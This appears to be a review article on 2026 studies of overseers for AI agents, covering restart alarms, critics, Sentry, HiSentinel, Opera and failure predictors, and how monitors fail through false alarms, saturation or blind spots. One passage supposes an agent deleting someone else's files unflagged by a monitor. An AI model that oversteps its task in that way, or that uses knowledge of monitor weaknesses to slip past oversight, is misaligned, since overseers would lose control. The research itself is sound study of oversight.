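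After an alarm, the same agent starts again with a new budget and no memory of the first attempt. The code changes from that attempt are not applied at the start, but the agent can view them and apply them with a single command. A note warns that they may be correct, incomplete or wrong. Wang and colleagues chose this over a written summary because they had noticed that long summaries led the agent back to its old reasoning.

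The test covered 500 runs, five for each of 100 tasks that the monitor had not seen in training. The most aggressive setting, which aimed to stop at most 25% of successful runs, raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 71.8%. With the same alarms but a restart from scratch, the rate reached only 66.8%. The percentages convert into the following counts.

| | Restart with old edits on offer | Completely fresh restart |
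|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 114 | 114 |
| of these, rescued | 33 | 23 |
| Successful runs stopped | 80 | 80 |
| of these, spoiled | 7 | 22 |
| Net gain in successes | 26 | 1 |

Compared with a fresh restart, offering the old edits rescued ten more runs and avoided spoiling fifteen others. Most of the advantage therefore came from reducing the harm done by false alarms. By the threshold formula for interventions, a fresh restart helps only if the agent fails more than about 32% of its runs, and this agent failed 33%. Offering the old edits lowers the threshold to about 10%.

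After an alarm, the system waits for the agent's next edit, and then for five steps without another one, before stopping the run, so that it doesn't save half-finished code. When Wang and colleagues stopped runs immediately, restarts spoiled 18.8% of the wrongly stopped runs, compared with 8.8% when they waited. Apparently, if the stopped run was about to succeed, the new run can start from a nearly complete solution.

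The aggressive setting used 44% more tokens than letting every run finish, while a fresh restart used 18% more. Two other agents gained three to four points, but individually, each one's advantage over a fresh restart could be due to chance. An overseer who only wants to save money can use a stricter alarm and stop runs without restarting them. In the strictest setting tested, the monitor cut token use by 20% and stopped 67 of the 500 runs, 16 of which would have succeeded.

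Wang and colleagues also tried an existing method in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the run and sends the agent corrections. The success rate rose from 48.2% to 52.4% for the weaker Qwen3.5-9B and fell from 66.6% to 63.4% for Qwen3.6-27B. Both changes are about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce, but they fit the earlier evidence that the same intervention can help one agent and disrupt another.

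The gains from real alarms are much smaller than the 13 points that Shen and colleagues calculated, partly because their figure covers only the 21 of 150 tasks where the agent sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds. A 13-point gain on those tasks is about two points over the whole benchmark, if restarts gain nothing on the rest. Fresh restarts in the other study gained 0.2 to 0.6 points for the same model. The two studies used different budgets and tasks, but false alarms probably account for much of the remaining difference.

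### Starting afresh without discarding the first attempt

Restarting is less risky if the first attempt is kept. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tests a controller, a language model that assigns all of the work to other copies of itself. The controller reviews what they have produced, lists possible next moves, weighs these against the remaining budget, and gives out the next assignment. It can have a worker build on an earlier result, check it, or make a fresh attempt with no knowledge of the others. Every result is stored, so a fresh attempt uses budget but doesn't erase earlier work. When the controller decides to stop, it submits one of the stored results.

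Dahal and colleagues compared this with a simpler controller that had the same workers and the same limit on model calls, but chose each move in a single call after reading the whole history. At the highest limit, the more deliberate controller scored higher on all four benchmarks with all three models. Some of the differences were tiny (the smallest was 0.4 points). One of the largest was on ProgramBench, where agents must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. GPT-5.5 passed 71.5% of the hidden tests there with the deliberate controller and 63.7% with the simple one.

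It is unclear how much of this comes from restarts, because the two controllers also differed in their memory, how long they deliberated and when they stopped. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, the simple controller used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls, so it may have lost mainly because it stopped early. But early stopping can't explain the whole gap. With Claude Opus 4.8, the simple controller went from 376 to 768 calls as its allowance grew, and its score rose by less than three points.

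The deliberate controller sometimes judged results much better than the workers that had produced them. On a set of proof problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' own confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, little better than chance, while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. The gap was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

This deliberation uses up part of the call budget, and when the budget is small it can lower the score. With 400 calls on ProgramBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the deliberate controller and 62.7% with the simple one. The deliberate controller also did worse on chess problems. From a first look at those runs, Dahal and colleagues suspect that the extra checking led the model to change answers that were already correct.

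## Trials with an overseer in the loop

The most direct way to find out whether an overseer helps is to run the same tasks with and without one. Several research groups have done this with automated overseers, and their results conflict. In one trial, the overseer's warnings lowered an agent's success rate by more than 30 percentage points. In another, an overseer raised the number of tasks solved from 15 to 22 out of 50.

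### An accurate monitor that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues built their monitor, which they call a critic, from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on steps from recorded runs, labelling each step by whether its run succeeded or failed. When the critic's estimated risk of failure exceeds 60%, the system rolls back the agent's last action or adds a warning to reconsider, without naming a problem. The critic may intervene up to three times per task.

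The critic's AUROC was 0.94, which means it had a 94% chance of assigning a higher risk to a randomly chosen step from a failing run than to one from a successful run. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect critic would score 1.

The trial tested each of the two kinds of intervention with raw risk scores and with scores adjusted to match actual failure rates, for four versions in total. The table shows the best and worst version for each agent. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches and other tools.

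| Benchmark and agent | Success alone | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
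| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

The paper's abstract puts the largest loss at 26 points, which fits MiniMax's best result on HotPotQA, but on GAIA MiniMax lost 30 points even with the best version. The paper reports that no version did harm on ALFWorld, although its table shows losses of about one point for two agents.

Those small losses and Qwen-3-8B's gain of 2.8 points may all be due to chance. By the paper's estimate, the ALFWorld trial could reliably detect only differences of 4 points or more. The gain has a p-value of 0.014, which rises to 0.056 if it hasn't already been corrected for the four versions tried. MiniMax's losses are far too large to be due to chance.

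### Why good predictions did not help

AUROC measures how well a critic ranks steps, but not how many successful runs it interrupts at a given threshold. In one batch of 100 HotPotQA questions, the critic intervened three times on 78 of them, although the agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed only 42 when working alone. The critic therefore intervened three times on at least 36 of the 58 questions the agent could answer without help. The AUROC also comes from only 21 test tasks, so the critic may have scored well partly by recognising which tasks were hard. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) warns of this problem in failure prediction generally and recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

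Changing the critic's threshold didn't raise the agent's success rate to the 57% it achieved alone. Thresholds from 40% to 90% gave rates between 43% and 54%. The timing of the critic's interventions hardly seemed to matter on these questions. Random interventions at the critic's usual rate gave 49%, compared with 51% for the critic itself. That two-point gap means little, because the same critic setting scored 54.7% in the main comparison.

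Vasudev and colleagues traced the losses to questions that the agent alone would have answered correctly within its first two steps. When asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, the agent immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, the agent began to search, and the critic then interrupted the search. The agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

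The paper therefore advises against intervening in the first two steps. Waiting recovers 2 to 3 points, though it may matter less for long coding tasks, where the agent rarely has a finished answer so soon. On ALFWorld, however, allowing only late interventions removed Qwen-3-8B's gain.

The trial doesn't show why MiniMax suffered so much more than GLM-4.7. The number of interruptions can't be the main reason. Vasudev and colleagues point out that with adjusted risk scores the critic interrupted MiniMax 2.7 times per task and GLM only 0.7 times, but with raw scores the figures were 2.8 and 2.5, and GLM still lost no more than 3 points on HotPotQA. The two agents evidently respond to interruptions very differently.

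A perfect critic, one that triggered a rollback only in runs that were going to fail, would have helped a little. It would have raised success on HotPotQA from 57.0% to 64.7% for Qwen-3-8B, from 70.3% to 75.0% for GLM-4.7 and from 64.0% to 68.0% for MiniMax. Running every question twice and always picking the better answer would have given 68.0%, 77.0% and 75.0% respectively. (The paper's text gives a gain of 11 to 17 points for this second method, but its table shows 6.7 to 11.0.) Neither method can turn a success into a failure, so the gap between them means that rolling back in the middle of a run rescued fewer failures than a plain second attempt.

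Real overseers are also far from perfect. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a supervisor used hidden tests to tell a coding agent that its submission was wrong. The checks available without those tests, such as the agent's own test suite or a review by another model, did far worse than the hidden tests.

The pilot of 50 to 100 tasks that Vasudev and colleagues recommend can catch a collapse like MiniMax's but can't confirm a small gain. Even a test of 100 HotPotQA questions, each run three times, could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more.

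Another remedy is to train the monitor to predict what an intervention would achieve. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with two older 7- and 8-billion-parameter models as the agents. At each step, a controller could let the agent continue, hand the task to GPT-5.4 or quit. A controller trained to predict failure handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A second controller was trained on the recorded results of continuing, handing over and quitting from the same points. It handed over 35% of the tasks, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. When every task was handed over, 40% succeeded. However, on a scale where a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1, the second controller beat quitting every task at the start by only 0.03 points per task.

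### Advice about a diagnosed problem

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an overseer that tells the agent what seems to be wrong. At each step, a language model reads the task, the proposed action and the agent's last five steps. If the action has an invalid format, Sentry asks the agent for a corrected one. Otherwise it looks for loops, stalled progress and reasoning that doesn't fit what the agent has observed.

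When Sentry finds such a problem, it looks up at most five lessons in a "playbook" of earlier recoveries, then sends the agent a diagnosis, the evidence and some advice. Ten steps later, Sentry, which never receives the task's score, judges whether the agent has stopped the faulty behaviour and is making progress again. It adds a new lesson to the playbook only if both are true.

To test Sentry's advice, Ji and colleagues copied 200 runs just as Sentry was about to give it. One copy of each run received the advice and the other continued without it, and neither received any further help.

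| Result | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered within ten steps | 67 (33.5%) | 121 (60.5%) |
| Recovered only in this copy | 12 | 66 |
| Better final score | 25 | 74 |

The other 101 pairs, about half the total, had equal final scores. The advice therefore helped somewhat on balance, but a third of the agents would have recovered within ten steps without it. Some of the 25 runs that ended worse may have done so by chance.

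The final scores are better evidence than the recovery rates, because Sentry's own model judged recovery. That model, Qwen3.5-9B, is small and also served as the agent. Human reviewers agreed with its judgement in 81.8% of 99 cases, which is good but leaves room for error.

Sentry did harm when it gave advice without first checking whether the agent needed any. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent earned an average reward of 0.170 out of 1 alone, 0.468 with full Sentry, and 0.136 with Sentry but without that check. Removing the check raised the number of interventions only from 227 to 347 over 100 tasks, so the extra messages did a lot of damage. On AppWorld, the agent passed 25.6% of the benchmark's checks alone, 38.5% with full Sentry, and 23.7% when Sentry didn't check whether advice was needed.

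Even a few messages can be harmful. Ji and colleagues also tested their own version of Wink, an overseer that sends reminders to agents. On a set of 100 recorded website tasks, it sent seven messages in total, spread across six tasks. In those six, the average share of the task that the agent completed was 84 percentage points lower than when it worked alone. The sample is tiny, but the agent had been almost certain to finish these tasks without the overseer.

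Even useful lessons can hurt an agent's performance if they are always in its context. With the same playbook and interventions, keeping every lesson in context at all times lowered the WebShop reward from 0.364 to 0.296. The agent then had to judge at every step which lessons applied. An overseer who wants to warn an agent about loops should probably wait until the agent is in one.

Sentry's gains were large partly because the agents were weak. The agent completed a purchase in only 23 of 100 WebShop tasks on its own, and in 79 with Sentry. Ji and colleagues limited each of the agent's responses to 384 tokens, which may have cut some of them off before the action. Without the step that corrects invalid actions, Sentry's reward fell from 0.468 to 0.297. A stronger agent with a higher token limit might need less of this help. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B gained about as much, but it too had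 completed only 28 purchases without Sentry.

### Checking each action before it runs

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, moved the decision to just before an action takes effect. Their overseer, HiSentinel, reads the task, the record so far and the proposed action. It can allow the action, block it and suggest a correction, or pause the agent to ask a person for information or permission.

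To create training data, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read recorded coding runs, including what happened after each action, and mark the points where intervening would have helped. Human reviewers rejected 570 of its 2,252 proposed interventions, often because the mistake was harmless or the agent was already fixing it. Even with hindsight, a strong model proposed too many interventions. Zhao and colleagues then trained HiSentinel, whose larger version has 1.7 billion parameters, to decide when to intervene without seeing what happens next.

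In one task, the agent had to stop the documentation program Sphinx from warning about missing pages that its extensions would generate later. The agent proposed an edit with an empty branch that would still have let the program reach the old warning. HiSentinel blocked the edit and prompted the agent for a more focused correction. The agent then moved the check for generated pages ahead of the warning, and the repair passed its tests. Without HiSentinel, the agent didn't solve the task.

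The next table compares three overseers on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with Qwen3-Coder as the agent. All three use models of the same size. The first was simply told to inspect each action before it ran. The second is SWE-PRM, a 2025 method that reviews the agent's recent steps at fixed intervals, here every five steps, and sends advice based on a list of common errors.

| Overseer | Interventions | Judged helpful | Runs rescued | Runs spoiled | Tasks solved |
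|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 15 |
| Prompted to inspect each action | 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| SWE-PRM | 284 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| HiSentinel | 242 | 109 | 8 | 1 | 22 |

Raters judged 106 of HiSentinel's other interventions neutral and 27 harmful. They considered how sensible each intervention looked at the time, not what happened next, so the outcomes of the runs are firmer evidence. HiSentinel rescued 8 of the 35 runs that would have failed and spoiled 1 of the 15 that would have succeeded. By the threshold formula, it should help an agent that fails more than about 23% of such tasks, and this one failed 70%.

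The gain of seven tasks is encouraging but imprecise, because the numbers are small and a minor technical change can shift them. To save computation, Zhao and colleagues tried storing some of HiSentinel's intermediate calculations between steps. This should not have affected its decisions, but 13 of 896 changed in a matched check, presumably through rounding. The number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18.

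The same caution applies to Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that missed interventions do more damage than false alarms. Two versions of HiSentinel with weaker training raised fewer false alarms but missed more necessary interventions, and they solved only 17 and 18 tasks. Zhao and colleagues reason that an agent can often ignore a false alarm, while an unblocked mistake goes ahead. That is plausible, but these versions solved only four or five fewer tasks than the full one, and storing calculations alone had lowered the number solved by four.

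HiSentinel also paused agents that lacked information. On 100 tasks with important details removed, a simulated user who knew those details answered the agent's questions. Qwen3-Coder solved 33 of these tasks instead of 23. The other overseers could ask the same user but rarely did.

All of this concerns finishing the task. GPT-5.5 was instructed to mark an intervention only if it would make completion more likely. HiSentinel might therefore not flag an agent that deletes someone else's files on the way to a correct solution, even though it checks actions in time to prevent the deletion.

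### Advice at fixed intervals

Regular advice did poorly in SWE-PRM, but *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found large benefits from it in a test on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A small critic reviewed the run every 5 or 10 steps, named any serious errors and suggested a general direction. With trained critics, six agents gained between 5.6 and 16.0 percentage points. These figures use whichever interval worked better for each agent, so they slightly overstate the benefit.

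Whether a critic helped depended on the quality of its advice. GPT-OSS-120B solved 20.4% of the tasks alone, 16.8% with an untrained critic and 34.8% with a trained critic of the same size. A slightly larger untrained critic invented commands in 19.3% of its responses. When it reported an error, it almost always told the agent to run the test script, whatever the problem was.

Some of the gains came from getting agents to submit their work. After step 100 of 150, the system also told the agent how many steps were left and advised it to submit soon. GLM-4.7-Flash, which gained the most, submitted work on 36% of tasks without the critic and 83% with it. More frequent submission can't explain all the gains, though, because o3-mini already submitted work on 99.4% of its tasks and still gained 10.4 points.

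Zhao and colleagues tried the best publicly released version of this critic on their 50 tasks, and it made little difference. With the critic, Qwen3-Coder solved 14 tasks instead of 15, and Devstral solved 12 instead of 10. Neither agent had been part of the original study, and 50 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines regular reviews with reviews triggered by events, such as a repeated command or a claim to have finished. The critic, GPT-5.6 Sol, can either let the agent continue or write a note about one problem. The note must include evidence and a way to tell when the problem is gone. A second call to the same model, the audit, then accepts or rejects the note. The table shows Qwen3.8-27B's average success rates over three runs.

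| Overseer | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| SWE-PRM | 68.9% | 77.7% | 36.6% |
| Opera without audits | 68.5% | 78.3% | 36.9% |
| Opera | 73.8% | 79.3% | 41.3% |

SWE-PRM now helps a little. It uses a far stronger model than in the trial where it spoiled six runs, it advises a better agent, and events now trigger its reviews. Without its audits, Opera does about as well as SWE-PRM. The audits, which also check whether a problem is gone before Opera closes the note about it, account for most of Opera's advantage on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE. On SWE-Bench Pro, the differences between the overseers are too small to interpret.

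### Which explanations have support

The best-supported explanation for the conflicting results is that needless or mistaken advice does harm. Ji et al. and Mei et al. each removed a check on the overseer and left the rest of the system in place, and agents succeeded less often. Gandhi et al.'s comparison of trained and untrained critics also supports this explanation.

The evidence is less clear on how much specific advice adds to a bare warning. Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation meant to fit the situation. Qwen-3-8B rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57% it reached on its own, while MiniMax fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. But the template in the paper gives only the predicted risk of failure and a general request to think more carefully, so the experiment barely tested specific advice.

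Gandhi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 as a critic for Qwen3-32B. Qwen solved 8.8% of the tasks alone, 26.8% with general guidance from Opus and 40.6% when Opus could suggest exact commands and code. In a sample of 50 tasks, Qwen copied more than 30% of its final code from Opus's advice in 23 cases when the advice was detailed, and in one case when it was general. Detailed advice from a much better model can work very well, but the adviser then does much of the task itself.

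A supervisor can also help by changing the agent's approach. In *PILOT in the Loop* (2026), the agent Kimi-K2.6 had to write a program that defeats five others in the game Core War. It spent more than twenty minutes adjusting one design and kept getting draws. The supervisor told it to find a published program and test it against the five actual opponents. The agent did so and met every required win rate. This is a single success selected as an example, so it shows only that such advice can work.

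Agents sometimes benefit from advice even when the adviser knows no more than they do. When Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash served as their own critics within Opera, each gained 6.2 points on DeepSWE. The weaker Qwen3.5-9B gained at most 2.7 points from its own advice, but at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol's advice on the two benchmarks where Qwen3.5-9B could solve anything. A model that doesn't understand the task probably can't give itself much useful advice.

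None of these trials tested whether timing matters by giving the same advice before and after an action. The closest is the trial of an overseer that simply inspected each action before it ran, which barely helped. The smaller version of that overseer, with 0.6 billion parameters, reduced the number of solved tasks from 15 to 9, so seeing an action before it runs is of little use to an overseer that can't judge it.

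The timing of an interruption might affect the agent's recovery, because an agent may repeat a faulty call once that call is in its record. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that had made a faulty tool call. With the failed call and its error message in the record, all six became more likely to write the same call again. The models' most likely output repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, up from none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the text of the call, regardless of the response to it. Blocking an action might therefore help only if the software also removes the proposed action from the agent's record. Larger models may be less prone to this copying.

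### Stronger agents

Advice may be more likely to spoil a good run when the agent is stronger. Mei and colleagues found that, with advice, stronger agents solved more of the tasks they had never solved alone than weaker agents did, but also failed more often on tasks they had always solved alone. The researchers suggest that stronger agents follow advice more readily, whether it is right or wrong. Weaker agents still tended to gain more overall because they had more failures to correct.

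Monitors may also misjudge capable agents more often. When five supervisors in *ReplayRCA* (2026) watched successful runs, they raised false alarms in 18% of cases for the strongest agent and 8% for weaker agents. The supervisors watched many of the same runs, so the difference could be chance.

Evidence on leading commercial models is limited. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 33 of the 50 coding tasks with HiSentinel and 30 without it, and 61 of the 100 tasks with missing details, compared with 58 without it. Gains this small could be due to chance, and the system used 58% more tokens on the coding tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* recommends comparing interventions at equal numbers of attempts. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether an overseer is a better use of the extra tokens than letting the agent retry some tasks.

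An overseer can instead let a strong agent decide when it needs help. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* describes a tool that lets an agent consult the stronger Claude Opus during a task. According to the podcast SuperDataScience, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet scored 2.7 points higher with this adviser on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repairs in nine programming languages. This approach avoids interrupting an agent that is doing well, but the agent is unlikely to ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed.

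## How well monitors and people judge when to step in

When an agent hasn't noticed its mistake, a monitor or a person has to judge whether it needs help. This is hard because an error the agent is about to fix often looks just like one it will never fix.

### Predicting which errors an agent will repair

Duan and colleagues trained a program, ReCoF, to predict as soon as an error occurs whether the agent will repair it without help. The program receives the task and up to five steps of the agent's record, ending with the error.

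The first of its two parts is a set of small classifiers, which Duan and colleagues call Recovery Pattern Experts. These learned from 559 past errors with known outcomes. Some work from the text of the run, some from the screenshots and some from both, and each gives a score for how likely the error is to stay unrepaired. The second part, Conditional Decision Fusion, asks a language model (GLM-5.3-Flash) whether the agent will recover. The answer changes how much each classifier counts. Let $a$ be 1 if the language model predicts no recovery and 0 if it predicts recovery. Classifier $j$ then has roughly the weight

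$$w_j(a) = u_j + (2a-1)\,v_j ,$$

which is $u_j + v_j$ in the first case and $u_j - v_j$ in the second. ReCoF fits both numbers on another 228 errors, so it can learn to trust a classifier more when the language model is pessimistic than when it is optimistic.

On 238 test errors, ReCoF's Macro-F1 was between 73% and 74% for each of three agents. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on repaired and unrepaired errors, so a program can't score well by always predicting the more common outcome. ReCoF found 75% of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet left unrepaired, 64% of those left by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 59% of those left by Kimi K2.5. GLM-5.3-Flash, prompted directly, found 57%, 57% and 44% for the same three agents, with Macro-F1 scores of 69%, 73% and 62%.

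The next table converts the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet into counts per 100 errors, of which the agent repaired 56 and left 44.

| Policy | Unrepaired errors flagged | Unrepaired errors missed | Needless stops | Repaired errors left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at every error | 44 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Ask a language model | 25 | 19 | 11 | 45 |
| ReCoF | 33 | 11 | 15 | 41 |

ReCoF catches eight more unrepaired errors than asking a language model does, but it also makes four more needless stops. It is therefore the better choice unless a needless stop does about twice as much harm as a useful one does good. That could happen with an agent like MiniMax-M2.1, which in some cases lost half or more of its successes when a monitor kept interrupting it.

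For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two methods were almost equally accurate. ReCoF judged 48.2 of 63 errors correctly, averaged over five training runs, and the language model alone judged 48 correctly. ReCoF's advantage was larger for Kimi K2.5 (42.4 of 55 correct, against 37), but that test included only 18 unrepaired errors. The design also seems fragile. When Duan and colleagues kept both parts but stopped the language model's answer from changing the classifiers' weights, Macro-F1 for Sonnet 4.5 fell to 61.5%, well below the language model's score alone.

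ReCoF's task is also easier than a live overseer's, because its input already identifies the step with the error. It was trained on earlier runs of the same three models, so using it on a new agent would probably require labelled errors from that agent. It also predicts only once, whereas an overseer who can wait two more steps will often see the agent fix the error.

### Warnings before a run is lost

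A monitor of live runs has to detect that a run is going wrong without anyone pointing to the error. *Failure as a Process* tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs, half of which had failed, without showing it how they ended. The researchers cut the runs off at 2,659 points in total, and at each point the monitor had to classify whether the run was already past its lock-in, the step after which the agent never recovered.

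When the monitor flagged a run as lost, it was right 82% of the time. But it flagged only 18.2% of lost runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. How much the requirements helped depended on what had caused the failure.

| Cause of the decisive error | Recognised from task name | Recognised with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |
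| False assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Limited capability | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |

An agent's record shows when it is struggling with a broken network connection, but a monitor has to read the user's request to notice that the agent wrote a spreadsheet instead of a chart. Giving a monitor the full requirements is therefore an easy improvement, though this monitor still missed about 71% of the lost runs.

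The monitor flagged only 3.7 to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero. *Failure as a Process* concludes that the monitor lacks foresight, but the test wasn't well suited to measuring this because the monitor had to say whether the run was *already* lost. A perfect monitor would therefore have flagged nothing before lock-in. A monitor that had to predict failure might warn earlier, probably with more false alarms. The monitor's low recognition rate for runs that were already lost is stronger evidence of a weakness, but annotators placed the lock-in with hindsight, so some of those runs may still have been recoverable.

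False alarms were rare, at 2 to 3% on the early parts of successful runs, but they make up a larger share of all alarms when most runs are going well. Suppose the monitor checks 1,000 runs, of which 100 are lost. At these rates, it would flag about 29 of the lost runs and 22 of the other 900, so more than 40% of its alarms would be false.

Zhao and colleagues trained HiSentinel, an overseer that checks coding actions before they run. It scored a Macro-F1 of 82% when deciding whether to allow, correct or pause each of 1,243 test actions. But when it had to find the decisive error in failed runs from another benchmark, it identified the exact step in only 10% of them and came within one step in 16%. These results exaggerate the gap between the two tasks, because the test actions came from the same labelling process as HiSentinel's training data and the failed runs did not. Still, finding the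 right moment in a run seems to be much harder than judging a preselected action.

### Do people agree on the moment?

People have the same difficulty. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked three annotators to read one run of 56 actions and mark where someone should have intervened. The agent was repairing a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. For each action, the annotators could recommend a pause, a step back to consider alternatives, or a clarification. They were told that interventions should be the exception.

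They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was flagged by all three, and only six by two of them. Modgil measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} .$$

Three annotators form three pairs, so 56 actions give 168 comparisons. Annotators disagreed in 46 of these, or 27.38%. If the same number of flags had been assigned at random, they would have disagreed in 28.74%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2738/0.2874, or 0.047, which means agreement was barely above chance.

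One run and three people are too few to show how much overseers disagree in general. Much of the disagreement comes from one annotator, who recommended clarification 13 times and flagged none of the same actions as one of the others. The remaining two agreed moderately, at 0.35 on a similar scale (Cohen's kappa). The instructions evidently allowed very different readings. One annotator's first attempt flagged 53 of the 56 actions, and Modgil discarded it and explained the task again.

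The agent eventually fixed the bug without help, so the flagged interventions could at best have saved time.

Language models given the same instructions were no more consistent. GPT-5.4-mini never recommended an intervention. Claude recommended a step back at 6 actions in one trial and at 13 in another with the same settings.

Agreement was far higher when Ji and colleagues checked the decisions of Sentry, an overseer they built that gives agents advice. Two members of the team read 200 short stretches of agent runs and judged whether the agent needed an intervention. Sentry had intervened after 113 of these, but the annotators didn't know which. They agreed with each other on 94.5% of the stretches (kappa 0.89), and Sentry's decisions matched their final labels on 86%.

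Part of the explanation is that these annotators didn't have to choose the moment to step in. Suppose an agent repeats a failing command from action 30 to action 39. Two people who both want to stop it may flag different actions in the loop, and if each picks one at random, they will match one time in ten. If someone shows them the whole loop and asks whether the agent needs help, both will say yes. Modgil's measure counts flags on neighbouring actions as disagreement, so it may miss some agreement about roughly where the trouble is.

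The stretches in Ji and colleagues' test were probably also clearer than average. Sentry had picked more than half of them because it detected a symptom, and 14 contained an action that the software couldn't carry out.

People may still disagree about whether an agent should act when they all judge the same moment. For *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, three annotators read 156 scenarios and chose between acting and three alternatives, such as asking or refusing. Their agreement, measured by alpha (where 1 is perfect), was 0.54 on whether the agent should act and 0.44 on the choice among all four options. People may weigh risk and inconvenience differently even when they understand the situation the same way.

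The table compares these results with two from studies described in earlier sections. Kappa and alpha aren't strictly comparable, but the differences are large.

| Judgement | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent need to be interrupted for asking a needless question or a similar fault? | *Human Interventions as Labels* | 0.90 |
| Does the agent need help after this stretch? | Ji and colleagues | 0.89 |
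| Did the finished run complete its task? | *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | 0.77–0.88 |
| Should the agent act in this scenario? | *DelegationBench* | 0.54 |
| Which of 56 actions call for an intervention? | Modgil | 0.05 |

The 0.90 figure compares a person with a rule-based overseer. In a separate blind test, the same person and the overseer agreed at 0.92, or 0.79 before three typing mistakes were corrected.

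People can agree about whether an agent needs help and still be wrong. When Ji and colleagues withheld Sentry's advice, a third of the agents recovered within ten steps anyway. In replays of coding runs, most steps that judges had labelled as mistakes did not lower the agent's chance of success. A monitor trained on such labels learns to imitate human judgement, which is not quite the same as learning when intervention helps.

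### A monitor that could not register recovery

Modgil originally aimed to compare human labels with several monitors. One monitor treats the agent like a frustrated programmer, with a frustration level between 0 and 1. The level rises when the agent runs into errors and is supposed to fall over time. The monitor sounds an alarm whenever the level is at least 0.7.

In all five test runs, the level passed 0.7 by action 21 and stayed above it until the end. The alarm therefore sounded on 39 to 80% of actions, too often to help anyone choose when to step in. Modgil called this the "State Saturation Trap" and attributed it to the agents, which seemed to accumulate frustration without recovering.

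An erratum in the paper's second version traces this to faults in the instrument. The replay software gave the monitor an elapsed time of zero between actions, so frustration never faded. None of the eight rules that translated the agent's behaviour into emotions could reduce frustration either, so the monitor couldn't have registered a recovery. Yet phrases suggesting recovery appeared in 21 of the 218 steps. The alarm rates still describe how this monitor behaved, but they don't show whether agents recover. The faults don't affect the disagreement between annotators, who worked without the monitor.

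Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, then replayed 20 runs with the fading switched on and with different intervals between actions. Frustration has a half-life of 150 seconds, so over an interval of $\Delta t$ seconds its excess above the normal level shrinks by the factor

$$2^{-\Delta t/150} .$$

After 1.5 seconds, 99% of the excess remains, and after a minute, 76% remains. At intervals of up to one second, the alarm still stayed on permanently once it started. At one-minute intervals, only one run triggered it. The same agent behaviour could therefore produce a constant alarm or almost no alarms, depending on how quickly the agent's tools responded.

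A monitor that counts actions instead of seconds avoids this dependence. Sounding the alarm only when frustration crosses the threshold reduced alarms to at most three per run. Neither change made the alarms match the moments that people had chosen, but the annotators agreed so little that it is unclear what a match would have shown.

### When users take control

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded when people step in. Twenty participants each carried out 20 web tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o, now an old model. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over. On the ten tasks all participants shared, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the user took 1.6.

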